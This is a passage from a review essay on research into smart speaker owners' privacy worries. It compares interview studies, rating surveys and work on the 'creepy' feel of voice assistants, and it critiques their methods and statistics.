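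This is only weak evidence against an effect of information. The questions were about people's feelings toward "online companies" in general, which one report about a television is unlikely to change. Everyone also saw some advertising traffic, so comparing the two groups cannot show how people would react when they first learn about it.

About 59% of the participants who answered an open-ended question said the report matched their expectations, with almost no difference between the two groups. Some had known what their device collected, and 20 people said the report showed less data sharing than they had feared. But 15 described such practices as normal or unavoidable. One of them said the report was as expected because "all smart devices are using and abusing our data". Owners like this may not list storage or data collection as a concern, but telling them the facts would not change that,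 because they already assume their data is being abused.

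## Interviews with owners and with people who refuse the devices

Interviewers can ask owners why they report no concerns, which researchers can only guess from a survey. Interviewers can also talk to people who decided against buying a speaker.

### Who the researchers interviewed

Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users around the University of Michigan in the summer of 2017. The users first kept a diary for a week, noting accidental activations and times when they had considered using the speaker but didn't. An interviewer then visited them at home. The non-users had all considered getting a speaker and decided against it, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main or only reason was price. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, and interviewers asked about it directly only if the participant had not brought it up.

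*User Perceptions of Smart Home Privacy and Security* (Haney, Furman and Acar, 2020) reports on 40 interviews conducted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in and around Washington, DC, in the first half of 2019. All but one participant owned at least three smart home devices, such as voice assistants, cameras, thermostats and door locks. Interviewers first asked general questions about hesitations and concerns, and two-thirds of participants mentioned privacy at that stage. The interviewers later defined privacy and security and asked about each separately.

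*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* studied 16 smart speaker owners in Riyadh and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 13 of them men. Each spent a week with a kit that included a diary and a map of the home for marking where they felt their privacy was at risk. They also wrote down how they would react to invented situations, such as a guest using the speaker to access their contacts. Researchers then interviewed them over Zoom in August and September 2024. The interviews were in English, but the participants' main language was Arabic, so some may have struggled to explain themselves fully.

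Two researchers on the Michigan team coded batches of interviews and revised their codebook until it had 136 codes in 25 categories, and then one of them coded all the interviews alone. The NIST team started with codes based on its research questions and added others from the interviews. Two people coded each transcript separately before resolving disagreements. The Saudi team also coded separately and then discussed the results. None of the three papers reports an agreement statistic, which is reasonable for research that mostly explains how people think.

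### Reasons for refusing a speaker

Nine of the 17 non-users in Michigan did not think a speaker would be useful enough to justify the cost. The other eight refused mainly because of privacy concerns, which they brought up themselves.

Most of these eight did not trust companies to keep to their terms of service. One said that a company can change its terms at any time, so customers have to take it at its word. Amazon made this kind of change in 2025, when it withdrew the setting that kept some commands off its servers.

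Two other non-users trusted companies to record only commands but still worried about hackers, who had broken into Yahoo and into baby monitors. Another disliked companies selling personal data but saw little point in worrying about attacks on Amazon's or Google's servers. People can evidently worry about hackers without worrying about the companies, and vice versa.

Owners knew about many of the same threats as the eight privacy-minded non-users, and two owners also feared hackers. The main difference between the groups was trust. Many people in both groups were unsure whether speakers record all the time. Three owners took the history page in their account as evidence that the speaker kept only their commands. One non-user wondered whether the speaker also recorded other conversations, and said that seeing the history page would not change their mind.

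A speaker is also easier to do without than a phone. The same non-user thought a phone could listen too but felt they had no choice about having one. Fetterolf and Hertog, in *How consumers are navigating the Amazon/Alexa data dilemma*, describe young Alexa users who made the same comparison but saw no sense in giving up Alexa when they were not going to give up their phones or laptops.

Owners and refusers overlap. One NIST participant owned many smart devices but would not have a voice assistant, which "crosses the privacy line for me". Another had received an assistant as a gift and was still deciding whether to install it, after news reports of assistants laughing for no reason. In Michigan, a non-user who felt strongly about privacy said they might accept a free speaker.

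Many owners got their speaker as a gift or with another purchase. This was true of about a quarter of the 100 users in an online forum for *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022), a study by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, and of most of the people Fetterolf and Hertog interviewed. Owning a speaker is therefore poor evidence that someone has weighed the privacy risks and accepted them.

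### How owners explain their lack of concern

Most of the Michigan owners expressed few concerns. When interviewers asked why, some said they had "nothing to hide" or were "not interesting", so nobody would bother to listen to them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a person is listening, but not to concerns about targeted advertising, because software can process everyone's requests, interesting or not. Some of the non-users who refused the devices on privacy grounds also said they had nothing to hide, but thought they had a right to privacy anyway.

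Other owners argued that recording everyone all the time would take too much storage and computing power. Lau and colleagues reply that a company could still collect everything about particular people if someone compelled it to. Owners also reasoned that Amazon and Google would protect customers' data because they would otherwise lose business. That risk gives the companies a strong reason to keep hackers out but a weaker one to limit their own use of the data, which customers can't easily observe.

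Some owners said both that the company could not record everything and that nobody would care about the recordings if it did. Lau and colleagues interpret the use of two arguments as a sign that these owners were not fully comfortable. They may be right, but people often give several reasons for things they are sure about.

The diaries are better evidence that privacy played little part in these owners' daily lives. None of the 17 recorded doing anything to protect their privacy around the speaker, and none mentioned privacy when explaining where they had put it. Most wanted it where it would hear them best. Six reported accidental activations and found them funny, whereas recordings made this way had worried some owners in the Berkeley survey.

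By contrast, many of the Saudi owners muted their speakers, unplugged them or kept them in a bedroom for privacy. The researchers link this partly to Saudi norms about modesty and family reputation. But they used a kit that prompted people to think about privacy every day for a week, while the Michigan diary questions covered only recent experiences with the speaker. The studies also took place seven years apart, so the contrast is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

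### Resignation

Resignation is the belief that one has already lost control of one's data and can do nothing about it. A resigned owner can sound unconcerned. One Michigan user said "I don't care" about both Google and Amazon, but had once gone to some trouble to avoid Google's services and "just gave up" because it took too much time.

Lau and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 users accepted giving up some privacy for convenience, with varying degrees of resignation. Five others tried not to think about privacy, and one had never connected it with speakers. These groups are hard to separate. The paper lists one user among those who avoided the subject but also quotes them as an example of someone who had accepted the loss. This user said they knew privacy no longer existed but wished it did.

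Haney and colleagues coded resignation as a distinct form of unconcern and found it in eight of their 40 participants. Seven participants had no privacy or security concerns. In 24 cases, participants did not think their data was worth anyone's trouble. If these were 24 different people, at least 17 of them had some concern, because only seven participants had none.

Some participants dismissed one privacy concern but held another. Asked where his data went, one man said "who cares". He didn't mind if hackers got hold of it because his household did nothing "cool", but he worried that a burglar could hack his smart garage door opener. One woman thought it was crazy to believe that people did not already have all your information, but she hated targeted advertisements "with a passion".

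A coder who labelled these answers "no concern" would miss the remarks about the garage door and the hatred of advertising. Some resigned people have stopped minding, though, so it would also be a mistake to treat them all as worried. The useful test is whether the person would want things to be different if they had the choice. "I don't care if they know what music I like" suggests a lack of concern, while "They have my data anyway" could come from someone who is unconcerned or someone who is worried but resigned. A coder reading a one-line survey answer cannot tell which. Some of the 16 students who reported no concern in the 2018 survey may have been resigned.

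People's answers can also change during an interview. One Saudi owner first said "I don't mind" and later brought up weak passwords and leaked data. The researchers call this a privacy paradox, but he may have thought of these risks only as the conversation went on.

Asking people about Alexa rather than Amazon may also bring out fewer worries. Most of Fetterolf and Hertog's interviewees switched between calling Alexa "it" and "she". When they said "she", they were more likely to describe it as a friend or helper than as a technology company's product.

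### NIST's nine categories

Haney and colleagues sorted the main concerns into nine categories. For each category, the last column shows the closest of the five concerns that recur in other studies.

| NIST category | Example from the interviews | Closest recurring concern |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video access | The assistant overhears conversations about work | Eavesdropping |
| Data breaches | An outsider gets into the company's central server | Hacking |
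| Device hacking | An outsider shuts off or interferes with the system at home | Hacking |
| Financial exposure | A thief obtains the owner's card details | Hacking or data collection |
| Household profiling | Data from several devices reveals the family's habits | Data collection |
| Selling of data and targeted ads | Advertisements appear for something mentioned at home | Data collection |
| Unknowns of data collection | The owner can't tell what the device sends, or when | Data collection, in part |
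| Government access | A foreign government monitors the device through a chip | None |
| Physical safety | An intruder opens a smart door lock | None |

Participants mentioned audio and video access most often. The researchers' list of concerns has no category for storage or creepiness, although participants talked about both. One participant found it "creepy" that advertisements seemed to follow family conversations, and the researchers put this remark under targeted ads.

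Other studies usually have one category for hacking, but NIST separates hacking at the company from hacking in the home. In the 2018 survey, for example, the answer "I hope hackers don't have access to my info" counted as a worry about the device being hacked. It fits NIST's data breach category at least as well, because much of an Echo owner's information is on Amazon's servers.

Owners can do more to protect their own devices and accounts than to protect the manufacturer's database. A strong password makes a device or account harder to get into, and 17 of the 40 participants had set passwords or used other forms of authentication. An owner's only defence against a database breach is to give the company less information, which eight participants did, for example by entering false details or a rarely used email address. Several people who feared data breaches mentioned well-known cases at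 other kinds of companies, which had made them doubt that any large company could keep data safe.

NIST's division still leaves some cases unclear. One participant pointed out that anyone who stole his username and password could watch his cameras. The researchers treated this as device hacking, but the thief would only need to log in to his account. A thief might also have got the password from a data breach. Separate categories for the company's servers, the owner's account and the device itself would be clearer.

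The categories also mix causes, such as hacking, with possible consequences, such as burglary, lost money and being watched. Haney and colleagues allowed a statement to have several codes, so a worry about a hacked door lock could count under both device hacking and physical safety.

### Government access, physical safety and uncertainty

Some NIST participants feared surveillance by the US government, and others feared foreign spies. Six believed that the government collected smart home data directly. Government access does not fit well into the five recurring concerns because police with a warrant can obtain recordings from a company that has not been hacked and is not using the data for its own purposes. Some participants welcomed government access, and one thought it would be good to be able to replay recordings after a crime.

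People outside NIST's study share this worry. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, interviewed 17 users of Amazon and Google assistants and asked who might want to exploit the device. The users most often named hackers, government agencies, and advertisers or other data brokers.

Concerns about physical safety depend more on which other devices are in the house. Participants in the NIST study worried that someone could remotely open their doors, disable an alarm or change the heating. Some also thought burglars could use sensor data to learn when nobody was home, and one had decided against a smart thermostat for this reason. These fears are less relevant to an owner who only plays music through a speaker. Few of the students in the 2018 survey used their assistant to control other devices, which may be why safety is not among that survey's categories.

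About 40% of NIST's participants worried that they did not know what data their devices collected or how companies used it. Technical knowledge did not necessarily remove this uncertainty. One participant kept his smart devices on a separate part of his home network and monitored the data they sent, about six megabytes on one day, but much of it was encrypted. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) also found that uncertainty was a dominant theme in how users described privacy risks. It attributes many of these concerns to vague or mistaken ideas about how the devices work and a lack of trust in manufacturers.

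Coding uncertainty separately from worries about data collection is useful, although most studies would combine them. A clear explanation might satisfy someone who does not know what Amazon does with recordings, if they believe it, but not someone who knows and objects.

### Relatives, housemates and guests

None of NIST's main categories is about the people who share the home. *Household Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns about Shared Smart Speakers*, by Huang, Obada and Beznosov, lists the worries identified in earlier research, which were much the same as those in the student survey, and notes that few studies had asked about other members of the household.

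The team then interviewed 26 people from 21 households for a 2020 paper, *Amazon vs. My Brother*. According to LERSSE, their research group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), participants mainly worried that housemates would see personal information they shouldn't, or that people would misuse the device. Their main worry about outsiders was how the company used their data.

UBC's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?* reports that people's fears about their housemates depended on how well they understood the device. People who knew the technology well worried about its faults, such as a speaker mistaking one person's voice for another's and giving out private information. Those who knew less worried about what housemates might do, which sometimes included things the device did not allow. One man, for example, thought a relative could use his device to redial a number.

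Abdi and colleagues found almost the opposite. All 17 of their participants worried about unwanted listening, but none named a household member as a threat. This is probably because Huang and colleagues asked specifically about housemates, whereas Abdi and colleagues asked who might "exploit" a device, which suggests criminals. Some of Abdi and colleagues' participants did worry that relatives or neighbours would overhear the spoken code that authorises purchases, so they seem to have had concerns about their households without thinking of their relatives as attackers.

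Owners can also use a speaker to check on others. One Michigan user listened to recordings of people looking after the house, and called this "a little voyeuristic". Another kept recordings of the children as a memento. The two users whose husband or partner had set up the speaker did not know about the mute button, and one of them also did not know about the recordings page. Someone in that position could be monitored without realising it, and abusive partners are known to have misused smart home devices this way. One young Saudi owner had not told his family about the speaker in his room, so visiting relatives would not know there was a microphone.

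Guests may be uncomfortable with a speaker they did not choose. For *Owning and sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed nine visitors as well as ten people who lived with a speaker, because everyone who enters a shared room becomes an indirect user. In the Saudi study, a female visitor was uneasy about a device with a camera, and the researchers connect her unease with local expectations about women's privacy. Some owners in that study worried about what guests might do, and one kept his speaker in the bedroom so that visitors could not easily use it.

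A survey that asks owners about their own privacy will miss visitors' discomfort with the device. If an owner does mention it, a researcher coding the answer could reasonably classify it as eavesdropping, since the device may record the visitor, or leave it out, since the owner is not the one who is worried.

### Why interview counts are not population shares

Eight of the 17 non-users in Michigan refused a speaker mainly because of privacy. Among the 15 non-users Ofcom interviewed, the main reason was that they saw no need for one, though a few had a secondary concern about being listened to.

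Neither result shows how common privacy objections are among people without speakers. The Michigan researchers left out people who objected mainly to the price, which raised the share with other objections. Ofcom left out people who firmly rejected speakers and sent every participant a speaker to try, so it probably missed those who objected most. Even if the Michigan group had been a random sample, its 17 people would give a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 69%.

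Interviewers generally choose participants for variety. Haney and colleagues looked for active users with several devices, and nearly all their participants had a university degree. Eight of the 40 were couples, whose experiences at home would overlap. Abdi and colleagues continued until further interviews produced no new themes. This is a sensible way to find the range of worries, but it doesn't measure how common each one is.

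The questions also vary between participants. Abdi and colleagues changed their script when new themes emerged, so later participants could discuss subjects that earlier ones had not been asked about. A participant who does not mention government surveillance may still be concerned about it.

Some people also report someone else's worries. NIST's examples of concern about audio and video include a woman describing her husband's fear that the assistant listened to his work conversations, and a man describing his wife's fear of hacked cameras. So counting everyone who mentions a worry would give a higher figure than counting only those who have it themselves.

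Ofcom gives raw numbers instead of percentages to avoid suggesting that its results apply to the wider population. Haney and colleagues include counts only to give a sense of weight or point out unusual cases. They suggest using their interviews to design a larger survey, which could give every respondent the same list of worries.

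## Surveys in which people rate a fixed list of worries

People who rate a fixed list of worries have to judge how much each one bothers them, even those they have never thought about, such as worries about contractors. Researchers have drawn up these lists in different ways. Those surveying British users sorted worries by who might get the data. A Canadian team listed things that might happen to the data, and a Chinese team varied how far the data travels.

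### Seven possible recipients

Lutz and Newlands surveyed 367 British smart speaker users in late October 2019 for *Privacy and smart speakers*. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Respondents were 36 years old on average, and more than half had a university degree. The main results cover 336 of them, of whom 263 mostly used an Amazon Echo and 73 a Google Home.

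The researchers asked, "How concerned are you about the following privacy risks?" Respondents rated four to eight risks for each of seven possible recipients of their information, on a scale from 1 (no concern at all) to 5 (very high concern). Three of the recipients are social: other members of the household, strangers such as hackers, and the speaker itself, which some owners treat almost as a person. The other four are institutional: Amazon or Google, contractors who listen to recordings to improve the system, developers of add-on apps, and the government.

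| Possible recipient | Echo owners | Google Home owners |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 3.14 | 2.93 |
| App developers | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| Household members | 1.69 | 1.78 |

The other four recipients fell between these extremes. A rating of 3 means moderate concern, so the average owner was only moderately concerned even about contractors and developers. The highest-rated risk was contractors listening to private conversations, which Echo owners rated 3.44 and Google Home owners rated 3.11.

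After the April 2019 report about Amazon's contractors, similar stories about Google, Apple and others followed through the summer, according to Voicebot's *Privacy concerns rise significantly* (2020). The share of US adults who were moderately or very concerned about smart speakers and privacy rose from 46% in January 2019 to 53% a year later, and Voicebot links the rise to these reports. The reports may also have raised the British ratings, but they can't fully explain them, because app developers scored as high as contractors even though the stories weren't about them.

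Lutz and Newlands found no significant difference between Echo and Google Home owners for any of the seven recipients. Echo owners did rate the risk of contractors listening 0.33 points higher, as might be expected if news coverage affected worry, since Amazon's contractors were the first in the news. But with only 73 Google Home owners, a gap of that size could be chance (p is about 0.06).

The low average score for concern about household members could hide a worried minority. The spread of the answers means that up to about 16% of Echo owners could have averaged 4 or more. Lutz and Newlands point to reports of people using Echo devices for domestic abuse. Some respondents may also have had less to fear from others at home because only they had access to the account.

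By contrast, the people LERSSE interviewed about shared speakers worried mainly about their housemates, so the type of relationship may matter as well. Carreira, Berger and colleagues surveyed 90 people for *Who's Listening?*. Respondents were more willing to share their recordings and activity with partners and children than with neighbours or advertising agencies, but they did not want to give even the people closest to them full control of their privacy settings.

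A rating also combines two judgements, likelihood and severity. An owner may give hackers a 2 because an attack seems unlikely or because it would do little harm. Lutz and Newlands acknowledge that their questions can't separate the two, and suggest that future surveys ask about each separately.

### Contextual integrity

Lutz and Newlands focused on recipients because they drew on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to this theory, people expect their information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, rather than to stay secret. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may ask or reveal in a setting, so a teacher breaks one by asking students about their sexual orientation. Norms of flow govern where the information may go next, so a doctor breaks one by telling a patient's neighbour about the patient's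 illness. Nissenbaum later described any flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as consent. Suppose a child asks a smart speaker for a bedtime story. The parents may be happy for Amazon's servers to process the recording but object if a contractor listens to it, even though only the recipient and perhaps the terms have changed.

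The British results fit this theory, since people's ratings varied with the recipient, but they are a weak test of it. Lutz and Newlands explain the low household score by saying that people who are close have few norms about what they may tell each other. If the score had been high, they could have said that relatives were breaking a norm by looking through the recordings. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that respondents trusted their families.

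The statements also differed in more than the recipient. "Contractors listening to my private conversations" specifies what they hear as well as who hears it. A cleaner test would change one feature at a time. Lutz and Newlands describe an earlier study by Apthorpe and colleagues that came closer to this, with 3,840 combinations of features for smart home devices. In that study, consent and emergencies did the most to make a data flow acceptable. Some of the worry about contractors may therefore arise because nobody asked owners for permission. If so, sorting worries by recipient alone would miss that reason.

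### Four statements for young Canadians

Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 for *From Framework to Practice*. All had used a voice assistant in the previous month, though 40.5% said they rarely used one. The survey covered assistants on phones as well as on home devices. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements measured perceived risk.

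| What the statement was about | Mean | Closest recurring concern |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that unauthorised parties could access voice data | 3.72 | Hacking |
| Worry about recording without full awareness or consent | 3.62 | Eavesdropping |
| Unease about how long the company stores recordings | 3.56 | Storage |
| Concern about the amount of personal information collected | 3.53 | Data collection |

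The average of the four is 3.61. Creepiness is the only one of the five recurring concerns that no statement covers. Agreeing with any of the statements means more concern, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The scales also have different labels, so the 3.61 average does not show that young Canadians worry more than the British owners whose average rating for contractors was 3.14.

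Unauthorised access came first, but the highest and lowest means differ by only 0.19 points, and the researchers treat gaps below about 0.30 as modest even when they are statistically significant. The wording may explain the order. Someone can believe that an outsider could get hold of their recordings without worrying about it, while the other three statements mention worry, unease or concern. "Unauthorised parties" could include a curious employee or a sister as well as a hacker.

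A more basic reason not to rank these worries is that the researchers designed the four statements to measure one thing, perceived risk. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. The scale's reliability score, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two statements. High correlations help a scale tell worried people from relaxed ones, but a statement about a worry that only some people share, such as creepiness, would probably correlate less with the rest and lower the reliability score. Scales like this are therefore better at comparing people than at comparing worries. Here, for example, respondents aged 19 to 24 averaged 3.85 and those aged 16 to 18 averaged 3.44, a gap more than twice as large as any between the four statements.

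Campbell and colleagues took the statements from existing privacy questionnaires and used themes from their focus groups to adapt the wording to voice assistants. They treated participants' worries about constant listening and storage as support for the statements on those topics. This check was sensible but not independent, because the researchers had organised the focus groups' questions around the same five subjects that the survey measured, including perceived risk. Participants could still raise unexpected worries.

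### Theory and people's own words

Lutz and Newlands object that the 2018 research behind the seven student categories "remains descriptive and is not motivated by privacy theory". The criticism is fair because the categories mix who is responsible ("hacking"), what happens to the data ("data storage") and how the student feels ("creepy nature"). A student who finds it creepy that a hacker might reach stored recordings could fit all three. Sorting every worry by who receives the data makes gaps easier to see. For example, none of the seven categories concerns the people who share the home, which a researcher working through a list of recipients would notice.

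People who answer in their own words bring up worries that a list leaves out. Young Canadians in the focus groups suspected that the advertisements they saw were based on their conversations, and one avoided discussing medical matters with their parents near their phone. Campbell and colleagues treated this suspicion as one of their two main themes about risk. None of the four survey statements mentions advertising, so the survey alone would not have revealed this worry. Respondents could express it only indirectly, perhaps by objecting to the amount of data collected.

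Ratings of the seven recipients also omit some of what worries people. An owner who fears that a burglar will open a smart lock can give strangers a high worry rating, but researchers can't tell from the rating that the fear is about burglary. Someone who just finds the speaker creepy has no obvious recipient to rate.

Theory also had less influence on the British list than the objection suggests. Contextual integrity implies that recipients matter, but doesn't specify which ones a survey should include. Lutz and Newlands took their recipients from earlier research and the news, and they cite the 2019 reports to explain why they included contractors. If they had written the list a year earlier, they might have left out contractors, the recipient that worried Echo owners most. The students surveyed before those reports could hardly have named contractors either.

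The objection is therefore stronger against how the researchers grouped the students' answers than against letting students use their own words. Open answers are better for discovering worries, though a fixed list makes them easier to compare.

### How far the data travels

In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They first asked 21 Chinese owners, in six focus groups, to brainstorm what made an assistant's use of data seem risky. Participants most often mentioned how far the data travels (14 times), how sensitive it is (13) and how widely it is shared (12). The researchers interpreted these answers using privacy boundary theory, which was originally about conversations between people. The theory treats private information as something a person owns and anyone who hears it as a co-owner. The original owner expects co-owners to follow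 certain rules about passing it on.

The team then surveyed 412 Chinese adults and interviewed 40 of them. Each person rated the risk of 35 to 40 kinds of data, such as the location an assistant needs to call a taxi, from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). They did this for three distances and three degrees of sharing.

| Where the data goes | Mean | Who gets the data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 | Nobody outside the device | 4.59 |
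| Other devices in the home | 4.55 | The assistant's provider | 4.66 |
| Across the internet | 4.89 | Other companies | 4.85 |

Moving data around the home made no real difference to the rating. Sending it over the internet raised the rating by 0.34 points, and passing it from the provider to other companies raised it by 0.19. In interviews, people described the home as a place where they felt in control, and thought of other companies as strangers. One compared sharing data with them to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house".

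Perceived risk rose only slightly at these two boundaries on a seven-point scale, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the change when they say it "surged". Data that never left the device already scored 4.59, above the middle of the scale, so most of the perceived risk did not depend on distance. The type of data made a bigger difference, with communication data averaging 4.89 and data about daily tasks 4.30. Each participant also rated every distance, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected the ratings to differ.

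It is also unclear how much people agreed about the order. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For distance, W was between 0.73 and 0.81 within each of five groups of functions, such as health and search, but only 0.16 overall. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if nearly everyone put the internet last in all five groups, they should also have put it last overall.

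When the survey said that data sent over the internet was encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with the key could read it, people rated it about as risky as data that stayed at home. As one interviewee pointed out, encryption doesn't limit what the company does with the data once it arrives. Much of the worry about the internet may therefore be a fear of interception, which is close to the hacking concern. Removing names and other identifying details did less to reassure people about other companies. Some doubted that the companies would do it, and others did not see how anyone could make the layout or sounds of their home anonymous.

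The second half of the Chinese scale is in effect a short list of data recipients. As in the British survey, people were more concerned about outside companies than about the company that runs the assistant. The two samples differed in country, year and method, so their agreement is better evidence than either survey gives alone.

Distance itself is less useful for sorting worries about today's speakers. Echo owners can no longer opt out of Amazon's cloud, so nearly everything they say to Alexa leaves the home. The table shows where some of the worries described so far would fit in each system.

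| Worry | By what happens | By who gets the data | By how far it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor hears a family argument | Eavesdropping | Contractors | To the provider or another company |
| Amazon keeps recordings for years | Storage | The company | To the provider |
| A thief steals recordings from Amazon's servers | Hacking | Strangers | Beyond the provider, without its consent |
| A brother looks through the request history | No clear category | Household members | Back into the home |

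The brother is the hardest case for a system based on distance, because the recordings travel to Amazon's servers and back, but the owner is bothered that someone in the next room can hear them. Storage causes a different problem. The worry is how long Amazon keeps a recording, and keeping it for another year changes neither the recipient nor the distance.

### Whether worried people protect themselves

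Lutz and Newlands also asked how often people did 16 things to protect their privacy, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). They used factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike, and found three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Examples | Mean | Worries associated with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Muting, unplugging or covering the speaker | 1.76 | The company |
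| Data-related | Reviewing or deleting recordings, changing the password | 1.64 | The company, household members |
| Social | Speaking quietly, avoiding sensitive topics | 1.44 | Household members |

All three kinds of behaviour were rare. Among respondents, 51% never turned the speaker off when they weren't using it, and 72% never turned it off for serious or private conversations. The table follows the paper's results section. In the discussion, Lutz and Newlands write that worry about the company was associated with all three, including the social kind.

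Worry about contractors and app developers, the highest in the survey, had no significant link with any protective behaviour, and neither did worry about strangers. People who fear contractors may still take precautions, but the analysis could miss the connection because it measured the link for each worry while holding the other six constant. Someone who distrusts Amazon's contractors probably distrusts Amazon as well, and the analysis could then attribute their behaviour to worry about the company. The overlap was considerable, since by the paper's own measure the other variables could predict about 69% of the variation in worry about developers.

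This overlap may also explain the odd finding that people who worried more about the government did less to manage their data. Lutz and Newlands suggest that these people may be pragmatic, tired or cynical, which would fit the resignation that interviewers have found among owners. But when worries are this closely related, a negative link can also arise from how the analysis separates their effects.

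In a footnote, Lutz and Newlands report a second analysis that complicates the finding about the company. They combined worries about the speaker, household members and strangers into a social score, and the four institutional worries into another score. A higher social score was associated with more of all three protective behaviours, while the institutional score had no significant link with any. Combining the institutional worries could have hidden a real effect of distrusting the company, because the score also included worry about the government, which had the opposite association. The link between social worries and protective behaviour is the safer finding because it appears in both analyses. It is a little surprising, since people worried least about household members. Perhaps the few who distrust someone at home have a more immediate reason to act and can see whether their precautions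 work.

Alorini, Abahussein and colleagues used the same three kinds of behaviour to compare countries in *Cultural Dimensions of Privacy Behaviours in Smart Speakers*, a review of 14 studies. They report that 65% of British participants took technical measures, compared with 72% of Americans and 45% of the Dutch. These percentages are unreliable. The review counts 216 participants across its five British studies, but one of them, Lutz and Newlands' survey, had 367. The Dutch figure comes from a single study with about 25 participants.

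In the Canadian survey, the correlation between perceived risk and protective behaviour was 0.307, so perceived risk alone accounts for about 9% of the variation in protective behaviour. Perceived risk averaged 3.94 among the quarter of respondents who protected themselves most and 3.31 among the quarter who did so least. Even the least active quarter averaged above the middle of the scale, so their inaction doesn't show that they were unconcerned.

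People favored precautions that took less effort. Refusing to use certain features scored 3.98, while deleting voice history scored 2.47 and reviewing permissions 2.41. Some focus group participants said they didn't know where to find the settings.

Campbell and Shrestha (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, used a statistical model of how the answers were related to analyse the same 469 responses. People's confidence in managing their own privacy was the strongest predictor of protective behaviour, ahead of perceived risk. The difference is probably small, since a simple regression on the published correlations gives weights of about 0.38 for confidence and 0.32 for perceived risk. People who saw more benefits in the assistant did slightly less to protect themselves. Similarly, British owners who valued their speaker for its usefulness took fewer technical and social precautions.

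Campbell and Shrestha conclude that young people need confidence before they will act. That is plausible, but acting could also make them more confident, and because respondents answered all the questions at one time, the survey can't show which came first. A person who has deleted their voice history knows where the setting is, and will feel more confident about using it. Some of the questions are also very similar. One measure of confidence was whether respondents knew how to adjust their privacy settings, and one measure of behaviour was how often they reviewed or updated permissions. People who do this will almost certainly say they know how to adjust their settings.

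## What people mean when they call a device creepy

Creepiness is a feeling about the device, whereas hacking, eavesdropping, storage and data collection are things that could happen to an owner's speech or data. People can find a smart speaker creepy because it listens, because a hacker might get in, or for no reason they can name. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to treat creepiness as a separate worry or as a feeling that accompanies the others, and their choice affects how common it appears to be.

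### What people describe as creepy

For *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, researchers held 11 focus groups with 65 employees of two US universities, 43 of whom used a voice assistant at home or on a phone. Near the end of each session, a moderator played an Amazon advertisement for the Echo Show, then a new device with a camera and a screen. In nearly every group, both users and non-users called it "creepy" without prompting. The researchers didn't include the word in their published list of codes, so we can't tell from the study how many people used it.

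Some of these remarks were about being overheard. One participant didn't mind an assistant that she had to call, but found it creepy if it was still listening when, in her words, "I don't want it to be listening anymore". In the 134 reviews that mention creepiness, Fruchter and Liccardi also found common worries about the device overhearing conversations or passing them to outsiders. One reviewer called the speaker an "amazing spy for NSA". Coding such remarks as concerns about eavesdropping would leave out only their tone.

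Advertisements that seem to follow a conversation are harder to classify, and three research teams put similar reports of them in three different categories. Fruchter and Liccardi quote one reviewer under creepiness: "I get random advertisements on my computer purely based off of conversations". For *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) surveyed 120 UK owners of smart devices and interviewed 15 people. One interviewee had noticed such advertisements, which the researchers treated as a problem of transparency. Haney and colleagues put a similar "creepy" remark under targeted advertising.

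People also found it creepy when a device spoke without being addressed. In the US focus groups, one woman said that when a father in a film shouted for his daughter Alexis, her Echo apologised for not catching what he said. In February 2018, a Twitter user posted a seven-second clip of an Echo giving a "sudden creepy laugh" in a dark kitchen. *Alexa's Monstrous Agency* describes news reports that quoted owners comparing their assistants to poltergeists and murderous robots. The focus groups met while the laughter was in the news, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made participants more concerned.

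It is hard to call a laugh, or the feeling that somebody is in the room, a privacy violation, because neither reveals anything about the owner. One person interviewed by Seymour and colleagues said that Alexa "feels like it occupies a room". The microphone bothered him less than "the entity that speaks back to you". Seymour and colleagues discuss another interviewee's description of an "invisible person" twice, once under privacy and once under "uncanny" behaviour, their category for devices that seem too human. *Creepy or curious?* (2026), a study of accidental interactions with home assistants, also notes that the assistants' human-like features let people treat them like another person.

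Drop In, the feature that connects approved callers automatically, provoked the strongest reactions in the US groups. Only one participant had tried it and the others were responding to an advertisement, so their reactions are better evidence of first impressions than of how people feel after living with the feature.

### Unease at an ambiguous threat

Psychologists define creepiness more narrowly than most owners do. McAndrew and Koehnke, who studied what makes people seem creepy, defined it in 2016 as "anxiety aroused by the ambiguity of whether there is something to fear", or of what exactly the threat is. This differs from fear, which has a clear object, such as a burglar on the stairs. Creepiness is closer to hearing a noise downstairs and not knowing whether it is a burglar or the cat.

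In *Perceived creepiness in response to smart home assistants*, Raff, Rose and Huynh (2024) apply this definition to speakers. A clown can seem creepy because make-up hides what he feels, and they argue that an assistant's interface works like a mask, since users can't see how it reaches its decisions. This explains the reaction to well-timed advertisements quite well, because the owner doesn't know whether the speaker was listening or the timing was a coincidence.

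The definition fits the felt presence less well. Raff and colleagues distinguish creepiness from the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human, but Seymour and colleagues use the uncanny valley to explain why a talking speaker unsettles people. If Seymour and colleagues are right, people use "creepy" for at least two feelings, and a clear explanation of how Alexa works might relieve only one of them.

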